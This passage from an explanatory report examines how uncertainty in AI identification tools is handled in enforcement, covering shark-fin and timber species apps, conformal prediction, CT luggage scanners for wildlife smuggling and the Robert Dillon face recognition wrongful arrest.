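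Even so, many errors remain. On insects from a different source, a threshold that sorted 95% of one group (known or unknown) correctly still got 16% of the other wrong. Wang and colleagues had a multimodal model, which takes both pictures and text, compare each photograph with reference pictures of the 16 most similar species. The model could choose one of those species or report a new one. It identified 49% of the unknown flowers as new but only 16% of the unknown butterflies, and it gave the remaining butterflies the name of a species they did not belong to.

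### Lists with a guaranteed hit rate

A tool can also return several names. In a prediction set, the number of names varies with the tool's doubt, and the developer chooses in advance how often the right name must be in the set. Statisticians call the standard method conformal prediction. For a hit rate of 90%, it works like this:

1. Collect 99 fins of known species that the model did not train on, and have a laboratory identify them.
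2. Run the model on each fin and note the probability it gives to the correct species.
3. Sort the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 5%.
4. For every new fin, list each species with a probability of at least 5%.

The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 fins by the probability the model assigned to each one's correct species. If the new fin comes from the same kind of trade as the other 99, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and in those cases the correct species is on its list. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, although a poor model produces long lists.

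Officers need to know that a list with one name on it is not a certain identification. The guarantee is an average over all fins, so the list could include the right species 97% of the time for common sharks but only 50% of the time for a rare one. The guarantee also fails if new fins differ systematically from the 99, for example if the 99 were dry and the new ones are frozen. And the list can never include a species the tool was not built to recognize.

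Even without a guarantee, a list can preserve a lot of information that a single name loses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the most similar species was correct for 35% of the photographs, while a moderately long list of candidates often included the correct species more than 70% of the time.

### One fin, four hammerheads

The last remedy is to give a broader name. The tool adds up the probabilities of all the species in a genus and names the genus if the total is high enough. *Performance of iSharkFin in the identification of wet dorsal fins* describes an older tool, trained on 1,147 fins from 39 species, that named the species correctly 59.1% of the time and the genus 85.3% of the time. It was right about whether the shark was CITES-listed 94.0% of the time, so many of the wrong species it named must have had the same legal status as the right one.

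Take a dorsal fin for which a model gives these probabilities, invented for illustration:

| Possible species | Probability | In Appendix II after the 2013 vote | In Appendix II after the 2022 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalloped hammerhead | 46% | Yes | Yes |
| Great hammerhead | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth hammerhead | 16% | Yes | Yes |
| Bonnethead | 8% | No | Yes |
| All others | 3% | Varies | Varies |

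A tool that must name one species would show "scalloped hammerhead" and be wrong more often than right. All four hammerheads belong to the genus *Sphyrna*, which has a total probability of 97%. If no other species reaches 5%, the prediction set from the previous example would consist of the same four names.

Whether the genus *Sphyrna* is enough to show that a fin needs a permit depends on the law at the time. In 2013 CITES members listed the three large hammerheads but not the small ones, so the genus alone was not enough. A field guide from that period, by the Wildlife Conservation Society (WCS), told inspectors that a provisional identification gave probable cause to detain fins without permits, but urged caution with extremely small fins, which might come from unlisted species. An officer with a ruler could often settle the question that the model could not, since a large fin cannot come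 from a bonnethead. In November 2022 the members voted to list the whole hammerhead family. Since that listing took effect, the genus has been enough, and the officer does not need to measure the fin.

When a tool can tell that a fin is from a hammerhead but not which species, a good screen would show "Hammerhead, species uncertain. All hammerheads need a CITES permit." If the importer has no permit, the officer can hold the shipment and send a sample for DNA testing. The legal status should come from a table that the agency can update without retraining the model. NParks counted just over 30 listed sharks and rays when it launched Fin Finder, and two years later there were 134.

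A genus name is still too broad for some decisions. Nearly all rosewoods, the genus *Dalbergia*, are in Appendix II, but Brazilian rosewood is in Appendix I, where CITES allows almost no commercial trade. An officer told only "*Dalbergia*" knows to ask for a permit but not which rules apply. Permits also name species, so if a shipper presents one for smooth hammerhead, an officer told only "hammerhead" cannot tell whether the shipment contains scalloped hammerhead instead.

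### Asking a chatbot for the species

Inspectors' tools are becoming more conversational. *One way AI won't ruin the world* (Bohnett, 2026) discusses software, supported by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that lets inspectors describe what they have found through a chatbot-style interface. An officer could just as easily upload a photograph to a general multimodal model and ask for the species.

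*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI models do when a photograph does not show enough to identify the species. The researchers collected 3,253 bird photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers identify wildlife. The volunteers could identify these birds only to genus, and each photograph came with the reason: a blurred picture, a hidden feature, or two species that differ mainly in their song. The researchers added 31,885 photographs that people could identify. When not told they could decline to answer, the models usually named a species even for the photographs that the volunteers could not identify. All the models scored between 39 and 53 on a measure of how well their confidence separated the two groups of photographs, where guessing would score 50.

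Refusals also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. One model's refusal rate could range from about 3% to 23% across instructions that meant the same thing. Telling another to refuse if unsure raised its average refusal rate from 15% to 67%. When models refused, they tended to cite poor picture quality, and almost none mentioned the missing birdsong. An officer who read "image too blurry" would take another photograph, which would not help.

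The strongest general models in the study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025, and current ones may do better. But the study's results give reason to doubt that better identification alone will improve refusals. Within a family of image models, larger versions identified more birds but were no better at separating answerable photographs from unanswerable ones. Range maps, which show where each species lives, helped all the models identify birds but made the multimodal ones worse at refusing. At a port, the only location available may be the declared origin, which a smuggler can falsify.

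Models can answer with a broader name if the question allows it. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked a smaller model to classify the main object in a picture. For cars and aircraft, almost three-quarters of its answers were correct but very general. When instructed to be specific, it gave more precise names but also more wrong ones. "What species is this?" also calls for a specific name, so an officer would probably get a more reliable answer by asking for the narrowest group that the photograph supports.

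The researchers rank answers, from worst to best, as wrong, refusal, general and exact. That order suits a benchmark, but at a port the value of an answer depends on the law. "Hammerhead" is nearly as useful as "scalloped hammerhead" for deciding whether to ask for a permit, but "shark" is of little use.

### Look-alike listing

CITES members can list a species in Appendix II because trade threatens it, or because it looks so much like a threatened species that officers could not otherwise control trade in the threatened one. In 2022 they listed 19 requiem sharks for the first reason and the rest of the family, including the heavily fished blue shark, for the second. An officer who can tell only that a shark is a requiem shark therefore knows enough to ask for a permit.

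Listing look-alike species also burdens lawful traders. Each export of a look-alike species needs a permit, which the exporting country can issue only after finding that the trade will not harm the wild population. If its scientists lack the data or time to make this finding, a legal fishery can lose its export market. Members listed the remaining rosewoods in 2016, partly because the species are so hard to tell apart. Makers and dealers of guitars and clarinets then needed permits to send instruments abroad, even if the wood came from a species that was not in danger. Members exempted finished instruments in 2019.

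A look-alike listing burdens every trader in the species for years, compared with one importer for a week after a wrong identification. A good identifier could in principle make some of these listings unnecessary, but it would have to work for officers in every importing country, on processed fins as well as whole ones. No published test of a fin app comes close to showing that. For now, the listings make the tools safer to use, because if a tool confuses two listed sharks, the officer should ask for a permit either way.

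### Age, origin and permits

Even a correct species name often doesn't settle whether the trade is legal. Most listed sharks are in Appendix II, and commercial trade in them is lawful with a permit, according to MND's answer to parliament. Conservation International's *New app aims to take bite out of illegal shark fin trade* wrongly describes the listed sharks and rays as illegal to trade. Listed species make up over 70% of all fins at major trading hubs, according to Jabado and Abercrombie. A result of "listed" is therefore normal, and the officer should worry about a missing or mismatched permit instead. An app that displayed "illegal species" would mislead its users even when it identified the species correctly.

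Whether ivory is legal to trade often depends on its age. The United Kingdom bans nearly all trade in ivory, with exemptions including portrait miniatures from before 1918 and some musical instruments from before 1975. The ivory classifier cannot distinguish a new carving from an old one. The smartphone detector's training data included 414 pictures of antique ivory and 5,409 pictures labelled "ambiguous mammoth" in the "elephant" category. Mammoths are extinct and CITES does not cover them, so the detector can label as "elephant" objects that are lawful to trade in many countries. CITES also distinguishes elephants by country, listing those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe in Appendix II and all others in Appendix I, but a photograph of a piece of elephant skin does not show which country it came from.

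Tamosiunas et al. and Kulkarni et al. tested only pictures and did not follow any flagged item to a seizure, a laboratory or a court. Singapore is better placed to measure the harm because DNA testing follows the app. A member of parliament had asked MND what percentage of shark fin shipments undergo DNA analysis, but MND's answer gave no figure. NParks could publish that percentage and the number of shipments that officers held because of the app and DNA testing then cleared.

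## Scanning luggage for smuggled wildlife at customs

A luggage scanner has to search every bag on the belt, whereas a fin app is used on an object that an officer has already found. Nearly all bags contain no smuggled wildlife, so false alarms can easily outnumber real finds. But an officer can open a bag in minutes and usually see whether the scanner was right, a check that the timber inspector doesn't have.

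### Sixty-eight specimens in 5,900 bags

A team led by the marine biologist Vanessa Pirotta studied software that looks for shark fins, seahorses and sea cucumbers in CT scans of luggage, and published the results in the journal *Frontiers in Ocean Sustainability* in June 2026. CT scans combine X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional image. The security company Rapiscan made the scanners and funded the research, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. *Where are you hiding the pangolins?*, a review of border screening methods, points out that the United States and Europe already require CT for hold luggage. So airports could run wildlife software on machines they bought to find explosives.

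Most of the 68 specimens came from the Australian Museum, which held them after past seizures. The researchers bought others from a Sydney grocer. They prepared about 3,500 bags with a specimen hidden among items such as toys, clothes and tin foil, and about 2,400 without one. *Seahorses and shark fins are illegally trafficked* (Pirotta, 2026) mentions only 298 scans, so many of the 3,500 bags were probably composites, made by inserting a scan of a specimen into an image of a bag. Each specimen appeared in about 50 bags on average, so the test shows much less about how the software would handle a new sea cucumber than the total of 3,500 suggests.

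Mongabay gives detection rates of 95% to 96% for shark fins and seahorses and 86% for sea cucumbers, while Pirotta's own article gives 95% for the first two and 85% for sea cucumbers. Scientific American's *Can AI detect smuggled sea cucumbers?* (2026) reports 92% overall, with a false alarm rate of about 13%. The 13% is most likely the share of clean bags in which the software wrongly reported any of the three animals, which is how the team defined its overall false alarm rate in an earlier study. Mongabay's figures are consistent with this, with false alarm rates of 9% for seahorses and 1% to 2% for each of the others, for a total of 11% to 13%.

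### From test bags to real parcels

The earlier study, *Detecting illegal wildlife trafficking via real time tomography 3D X-ray imaging* (Pirotta, Shen and colleagues, 2022), describes software designed to detect lizards, fish and birds. The software keeps the parts of a scan that are about as dense as organic material, splits them into separate lumps and measures 27 features of each, such as its size and shape. A random forest, which combines the results of 160 decision trees, then classifies each lump as a lizard, a fish, a bird or something else. If it classifies a lump as a lizard, the operator sees a green box labelled "lizard" around it.

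The researchers tested the software on 294 bags with animals and 4,088 without. It detected 82% of the animals and raised a false alarm on 1.6% of the bags without any, or about 65. In a press release from Australia's agriculture department, DAFF, an official called the scanner and its algorithms "very effective".

In *Detect and Trace*, Meagher, Cincotta and colleagues (2026) report testing the software on real smuggling cases. Between July 2023 and January 2024, they scanned 48 parcels that border officers in Sydney had flagged as suspicious and that held animals bound for export. The 2022 algorithm detected wildlife in 10 of them (21%), and a newer one in 27 (56%).

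The real parcels were more cluttered than the training bags, with lizards inside socks, printers and crisp containers. One consignment included crayfish, for which the software had no category. Small geckos were also harder to see than large lizards. Meagher and colleagues attribute the newer algorithm's better result to 78 additional lizard examples in its training data. But the newer algorithm was also a different kind of model, a neural network, so the trial cannot show how much the extra data helped.

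The trial also did not measure false alarms, because the researchers scanned no clean parcels. Software that flagged everything would have scored 48 out of 48. People had already found all of these parcels suspicious, so the trial does not show whether the software would find animals that people miss, which would be the main reason to install it. The marine software has not had even this kind of trial, which is a reason for caution about the detection rate of about 95%.

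### One bag in a thousand

Suppose the marine software scans 100,000 bags and one in 1,000 holds a target. It flags 95 of the 100 bags with a target and 13% of the 99,900 clean bags, or 12,987. Only 95 of the 13,082 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 0.7%. Nobody knows how common wildlife in luggage is, so the table also shows results for a rate of one in 100. It includes the same calculations for the 2022 software.

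| Software (detection rate, false positive rate) | Bags with a target | Bags flagged per 100,000 | Flags that are right | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine, 2026 (95%, 13%) | 1 in 1,000 | 13,082 | 95 | 0.7% |
| Marine, 2026 (95%, 13%) | 1 in 100 | 13,820 | 950 | 6.9% |
| Land animals, 2022 (82%, 1.6%) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,680 | 82 | 4.9% |
| Land animals, 2022 (82%, 1.6%) | 1 in 100 | 2,404 | 820 | 34% |

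The 2022 software misses more animals than the marine software, but its flags are much stronger evidence. A flag multiplies the odds that a bag holds a target by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is about 7 for the marine software (95 ÷ 13) and about 51 for the 2022 software (82 ÷ 1.6). Halving the false positive rate doubles the strength of a flag, while raising detection from 95% to 100% increases it by only about 5%.

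In the first row of the table, fewer than one in 100 flagged bags contain wildlife, but an officer who hears that the scanner is "95% accurate" will probably think that 95 in 100 do. The 95% is the share of bags containing wildlife that the scanner flags, and the officer doesn't know which bags those are. Accuracy ordinarily means the share of all bags classified correctly, which would be 87% here, compared with 99.9% for a scanner that never flagged anything.

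A single figure for all flags also hides a large difference between the three animals. Suppose one bag in 1,000 holds a shark fin and one in 1,000 holds a seahorse. With Mongabay's false alarm rates, between 5% and 9% of the shark fin flags would be right, but only about 1% of the seahorse flags. An officer with time for only some of the flagged bags should start with those flagged for shark fin, but can't do that if the screen shows only "wildlife detected". A more useful screen would read "Possible seahorse. About 1 in 100 of these alerts is right. Open the bag."

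### Opening the bag and detaining its owner

If one bag in 1,000 contained wildlife, officers would open about 138 flagged bags to find one that did. At five minutes per search, that would take about 11.5 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on staffing and on what else the officers could do, but a wrong flag delays the traveller only briefly.

If officers detained the owner of every flagged bag instead, they would hold 137 innocent people for each one carrying wildlife. They would also gain nothing, because searching the bag shows whether it contains wildlife. If officers find a fin, the fin is the evidence and the alarm no longer matters. If a thorough search finds nothing, the alarm shouldn't stay on the traveller's record as a reason for suspicion.

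Even a correct flag doesn't show that anyone broke the law. The researchers bought dried sea cucumbers and a shark fin over the counter in Sydney, and a traveller who packed the same products would set off the alarm. Pirotta told Mongabay that the software might have trouble separating legal from illegal samples of the same species. UNODC told Mongabay that "technology can flag a bag", but someone still has to identify the species and check for a permit. The photograph-based tools might help at that stage.

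The Australian postal trial used a second tool for one of these later questions, whether a seized lizard was wild or captive-bred. Penalties can be higher for animals taken from the wild. The team scanned 33 seized lizards with a handheld device that measures the chemical elements in their scales, and a model then estimated each lizard's origin. The model returned "undetermined" if the probability was below 65%, or if repeated runs did not separate the two origins clearly enough. About 40% of the lizards got that result.

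Meagher and colleagues concede that the result may not meet the legal standard of proof, and they treat it as intelligence. This caution seems sensible, because the origin models had been right 81% to 83% of the time in earlier tests and the result could lengthen a prison sentence. Investigators still included it in their brief of evidence, alongside statements from vets and reptile experts.

### What false alarms do to professional screeners

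The officer also has to keep taking the flags seriously after opening dozens of bags and finding no wildlife. The best evidence on this comes from airport security. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 airport screeners on simulated X-ray images. Software drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag held a threat. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre that ran the study, describes the three versions of the software. The first resembled the systems in use at the time, the second had a stricter threshold, and the third imitated a system switched on for only a quarter of bags.

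| Version | Explosives the software detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right. They followed true alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. They cleared most of the typical system's false alarms, so the final false alarm rate was about the same with all three versions.

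But screeners also dismissed true alarms, which psychologists call a cry-wolf effect. They detected 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every version of the software, even when the software alone detected 21%, because they could recognise the wires and detonators themselves. Bare explosives often look like a harmless organic lump. With the typical system, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on these, and therefore did worse than the software alone.

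Screeners mostly followed the alarms they could confirm by eye and dismissed the ones where they most needed help. Something similar could easily happen with wildlife. A seahorse has a distinctive outline on an X-ray, while a sea cucumber varies in shape and looks much more like other organic lumps.

The effect could also be stronger in real use. The table's figures imply that roughly 8% or 9% of the simulated bags held explosives, compared with about 1% to 2% at real checkpoints, where nearly all of those are tests. At that rate, only 4% to 8% of the typical system's alarms would be correct, and the marine software's share is lower still, at 0.7%. Compliance may not keep falling in step with the share of correct alarms, but officers who are free to dismiss alarms would probably dismiss nearly all of them.

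These screeners made the opposite error from Skitka's students, who followed a computer aid even when their own gauges contradicted it. But that aid was right 94% of the time, so the students rarely had reason to doubt it. A timber inspector who never sees the laboratory result also gets no reason to doubt the scanner, however often it is wrong. Officers who open flagged bags see the false alarms themselves, and may then trust the luggage scanner too little.

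When fewer than half of alarms are right, CASRA recommends giving screeners clear instructions to send every flagged bag for a second search, or having the machine divert those bags automatically. Screeners would still look at every image, since the software misses some bombs. Searching every flagged bag works only if there are few enough alarms. CASRA considers searching 5% of passenger bags feasible without extra staff, and 20% impractical. At 13%, the marine software would probably need a stricter threshold first, at least for seahorses, even though it would then miss more of them.

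### A box in the wrong place

A scanner can flag a whole bag or mark the suspected object inside it. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) studied 30 certified screeners and 31 students who looked for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid that they could set to give no help, to put a red frame around the whole bag as an alarm, or to put a red frame around the suspected object. The aid was right on 75% of images.

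Students did better with the aid than without it, but certified screeners did not. The screeners agreed with its alarms more often than the students did, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They may not have deferred to it more, because experts spot more guns themselves, and a screener who reports a gun counts as following the alarm even if they spotted it without the aid. The experiment cannot show whether a frame showing the location worked better than an alarm alone, because participants switched between the two freely.

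There is better evidence on what happens when a detector frames the wrong object. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners with an explosives detector that sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that also held a gun or a knife. Screeners missed more knives when this happened, even though the researchers had warned them that an alarm could be wrong while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the image.

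Wildlife software adds a new kind of box to the screen that screeners already use to look for weapons. A false "seahorse" box on one side of a bag could draw a screener's eye away from a knife on the other, so an airport that installs the software should test whether screeners still find weapons as often as before. Once an officer has decided to open a bag, marking the location does less harm and saves time. The officer can start at the marked spot but should also search the rest of the bag, because wildlife may be hidden where the software marked nothing.

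### Recalibrating from opened bags

Customs officers who open a flagged bag find out within minutes whether the software was right, so the agency can recalibrate it without waiting for a laboratory. To do this, the agency needs to record the following for every flagged bag: the software's score, the animal it identified, the location it marked and what the officer found.

Measuring how often flags are right takes many searches when targets are rare. If 0.7% of flags are right, 1,000 searches would produce about seven finds, and chance alone could make that three or 14. After 13,000 searches and about 95 finds, the agency would know the rate to within about a fifth. It could tell much sooner if the displayed confidence was far too high.

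The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the bags come from. If smuggling is ten times as common on one route and the luggage is otherwise similar, the odds that a flag is correct are ten times as high. If 4% of flags are correct on the ordinary route, about 29% are correct on the other. An agency can make this adjustment without retraining the model, but should base it on actual finds. Officers who search a route more often because they already suspect it will find more there even if smuggling is no more common, so the agency should compare finds per search.

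Officers who open only flagged bags see the software's false alarms but not the wildlife it misses. In the example with one target in 1,000 bags, the software leaves 86,918 bags unflagged, and five of them hold wildlife. Officers who opened 1,000 of those at random would most likely find no wildlife. Random checks would work well for timber, but here officers would have to open a very large number of bags to count the misses.

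Airports test their screening by inserting stored images of weapons into scans of real bags, which raises the share of images with a threat to about 2% to 4%, and by sending testers through with simulated bombs. Customs could do the same with seized fins and seahorses. The postal trial suggests that an agency's own test bags may be too easy, so the agency should copy the packing of real seizures and record everything a dog or an officer finds that the software missed. A hurried search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the software was wrong, because the officer may have missed a well-hidden seahorse and recorded a false alarm.

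### Risk scores and tariff codes

Customs agencies also score whole shipments. WTO's *Smarter Screening* describes DIRVA, a system that Lithuanian Customs uses on about 1,000 X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons a day. It gives each vehicle a risk score as a percentage, draws a box around any suspicious object and ranks the vehicles for inspection. Analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of about 60 wagons, or 30 seconds per wagon if they divide the time equally. The ranking lets them spend longer on the riskiest wagons, but any wagon the software ranks too low will get less attention than before.

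Staff enter the result of each physical inspection into DIRVA, so it collects the data needed to test whether its risk scores are calibrated. It also checks the quality of each image first and gives the reason when a vehicle needs another scan.

An analyst always decides whether to inspect, and DIRVA stores users' actions alongside the software's output, so Lithuanian Customs could calculate how often analysts overrule a high score. Finding out whether the analysts were right is harder, because nobody opens a high-scoring wagon that an analyst has cleared. Customs could estimate how often they were right by inspecting a random sample of these cleared wagons. This would take fewer inspections than with luggage if high-scoring wagons contain contraband reasonably often.

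There is little published evidence on how often customs officers override risk scores or the tariff codes that software suggests, which are the product categories that determine the duty on a shipment. A wrong code is usually less harmful than a wrong accusation, since customs can refund an overpayment. The officer can also compare the suggested code with the goods and the tariff's written definitions. A tariff tool should therefore show the two or three most likely codes and the feature that separates them, such as the product's material, so that the officer knows what to check.

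## The "93% match" that led to Robert Dillon's arrest

A police officer can't check a face recognition match as easily as a customs officer can check a luggage scanner's result by opening the bag. The police officer has to find out where someone was on a particular night. In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy in Fort Myers, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away. According to the warrant, face recognition had found a "93% match" between Dillon and the suspect. Dillon said he had never been to the city, and prosecutors later dropped all the charges.

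The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, filed for Dillon in federal court in July 2026. It gives only Dillon's side. The lawyers quote the police notes and the warrant directly, but they make many of their claims about the face recognition search "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe the claims but have not yet confirmed them.

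### From a phone photograph to a warrant

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man at the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer viewed the security footage and attached two phone photographs to his report. Dillon's lawyers believe the officer took them by photographing the computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

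The restaurant's manager told the investigator who took over the case that the man was a regular customer. The investigator sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition. The sergeant replied by email on December 15, and the investigator wrote in his notes, "The photos revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon."

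It is unclear which system produced the 93% figure. The first version of the lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), named FACES, a database that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across the state. The July version refers to an unnamed face recognition database and no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon remembers him saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage, and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was 100% sure the man was number two, who was Dillon. Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county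 from the day before the incident to the day after.

The case file has no entries for the next six months. On July 31, 2024, the investigator applied for a warrant. He repeated the sentence about the 93% match and added that the manager had picked the same man. According to the complaint, he left out the plate search, the phone call, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the distance to Dillon's home. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to make bail and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the case 59 days after the arrest. (The complaint gives 69 days, but its own dates give 59.)

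The omitted facts do not prove that Dillon was innocent, since he could have come in another car and plate readers do not cover every road. But the police could probably have found better evidence in the restaurant's app records. The man in the footage collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered through the app, which requires a phone number, email address or payment method. Dillon's lawyers believe the police never asked for those records.

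A timber inspector without a laboratory has only the identification tool to tell what a plank is. This investigator could not check the software's score either, but he had several other ways to check whether Dillon was the suspect. He used two of them and then allegedly kept the results from the judge. Better information about the software's uncertainty would have given him more reason to take the results of those checks seriously, but it might not have been enough.

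### What the message allegedly left out

Dillon's lawyers believe that the sergeant's email did not mention:

- how many candidates the search had returned
- the similarity scores of the other candidates
- the poor quality of the picture
- any warning that the result was only a lead and could not justify an arrest.

The complaint quotes the investigator's note about the email, not the email itself. The sergeant may have written "93% match", or the investigator may have changed a similarity score of 93 into a match when he took his notes. Either way, someone reported a similarity score as a match, which sounds like an identification. The email should show which happened if the two sides exchange documents.

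The number of candidates may have been the most important omission. A face recognition search normally returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces and can contain dozens or even hundreds of them. The manager's remark suggested that the suspect was a local man, so with the full list the investigator could have looked for candidates who lived near Jacksonville Beach. Because he had only one name, he could use the remark only as a reason to doubt the result, and he apparently set it aside.

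Showing the uncertainty on the sergeant's screen would not have been enough. The sergeant reported to the investigator, who applied to the state attorney's office and a judge, and by then only the name and the percentage remained. Face recognition software could produce a one-page report with the number of candidates and the picture quality. Agencies could require officers to attach it to any warrant application, so that the judge would not have to depend on secondhand summaries.

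The software could also have rejected the picture as too poor to search. Forensic guidance cited in the complaint recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, with the lower figure suitable only under ideal conditions. Dillon's lawyers believe the picture fell below this standard, but they give no measurement. A program can measure the distance automatically. If software rejects poor pictures, the police will lose some real leads, since a poor picture is often all they have. In this case, they could have sent the original video instead.

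### How the agencies responded

The Jacksonville Beach police said only that they submit all warrant requests to the state attorney's office, which alone decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment on a pending lawsuit, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). But the sheriff has said publicly that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause.

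The Pinellas sheriff's office denied that it had failed to train officers. In a statement reported by Good Morning America, it said that face recognition results "are never 'matches'" and that the system is "an investigative tool only". It put the liability on the officer who had decided there was probable cause. Holding the officer responsible for the warrant is fair, since he or she knew of evidence in Dillon's favour. But the statement does not explain why the software's results reach officers in a form so easy to mistake for a match.

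The lawsuit now names the city of Jacksonville Beach, its investigator, the sergeant and the Jacksonville sheriff. Dillon wants damages and written rules on face recognition. No court appears to have ruled on his claims yet.

### Why 93% is not a probability

Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes it, and scores how close two templates are. The developer chooses the scale, and a percentage means only that the scale ends at 100. Other systems score from 0 to 1,000, so the same two pictures could score 93% in one system and 610 in another.

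A higher score means that the software rated two faces as more alike, which is useful for ranking candidates. Nathan Freed Wessler, one of Dillon's lawyers, therefore went slightly too far when he called the 93% figure "meaningless" in News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026). But turning the score into a probability requires three other facts: how often pictures of two different people score that high, how many pictures the software searched, and how likely it is that one of them showed the culprit.

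FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose that the sergeant searched all of them, and that pictures of two different people score 93% or more once in a million comparisons. The real rate is unknown. The search would then return about 38 innocent candidates:

38,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 38.5

If the culprit was in the database and the software found him, he would be one of about 39 or 40 candidates, so a candidate picked at random would have about a 2.5% chance of being the right man. The table gives the same calculation for other assumptions. Its last two columns show how many candidates over many searches would be right if the culprit was always in the database or was there half the time.

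| Images searched | Rate of false matches | Wrong candidates per search | Share right, culprit always in database | Share right, culprit there half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 99% | 98% |
| 38.5 million | 1 in 1 million | 38.5 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 38.5 million | 1 in 10 million | 3.85 | 21% | 11% |
| 38.5 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.385 | 72% | 56% |

The table assumes that the software always finds the culprit if he is in the database, and that each person has one picture. Some people have several, so 38 wrong pictures would probably belong to fewer than 38 people. The top candidate is also more likely to be right than the last. Even so, a score of 93% could be strong evidence in a search of one town's mugshots and very weak evidence in a search of a whole state's driving licences. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, whatever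 the score.

The rate of false matches also depends on the picture and the person. A blurred or shadowed face contains less information, so more strangers resemble it. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, cite studies that found higher rates for people of colour, women, and younger and older people. The same score is therefore weaker evidence against some people than against others. Dillon is white, but most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match were Black.

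### A lineup built around a look-alike

The Jacksonville sheriff's remark about kicking an officer out would not clearly have ruled out this warrant, because the investigator had the manager's identification as well as the 93% match. Although the two look like separate pieces of evidence, Dillon's lawyers argue convincingly that they were the same mistake made twice.

In a photo lineup, officers place the suspect's photo among "fillers", photos of people they know to be innocent and usually choose because they resemble the suspect. This is a reasonable test when the witness's own description led the police to the suspect. But face recognition software picks someone out of millions because he looks like the person in the footage. The fillers are chosen to resemble him, so they look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who compares the six faces with her memory of the culprit will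 probably choose him, even if he is innocent.

Suppose a witness picks the culprit 90% of the time when he is in the lineup. In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, so the witness picks him at most one time in six, or about 17%. A pick then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by at least 5.4 (0.90 ÷ 0.167). If the innocent suspect is a look-alike, the witness might pick him 80% of the time, and a pick multiplies the odds by only about 1.1 (0.90 ÷ 0.80). Starting from the 2.5% in the example above, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to about 12% in the fair lineup but only 2.8% in the look-alike lineup.

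The manager was asked to identify the man, and she had seen him several times, so it seems less important than the complaint suggests that she did not witness his approach to the girl. Her familiarity with him makes the mistake more worrying, because she was still completely sure about the wrong person two months after the incident. The officer had also shown her the six photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her pick the closest one.

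Police could make such lineups more informative by taking the fillers from the same candidate list, so that all six faces resemble the culprit about equally. But they would not know that these fillers were innocent, and would have to investigate any the witness chose. It is safer to look for evidence that does not depend on the face, such as phone location records or the restaurant's app records, before showing anyone a photograph. A witness who has seen the look-alike may remember his face instead of the culprit's.

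### How well people review face matches

Many agencies rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using the system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. They gave participants a photograph and a list of possible matches that the software had drawn from a large collection of passport photos. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

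Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Dillon's lawyers put professional examiners' average error rate on such tasks at about 30%, consistent with that result. Training therefore seems to help, while experience alone does not, perhaps because the officers rarely learned which of their decisions were wrong. Passport photographs are much clearer than a phone picture of a security screen, so police would probably do worse with pictures like the one in Dillon's case.

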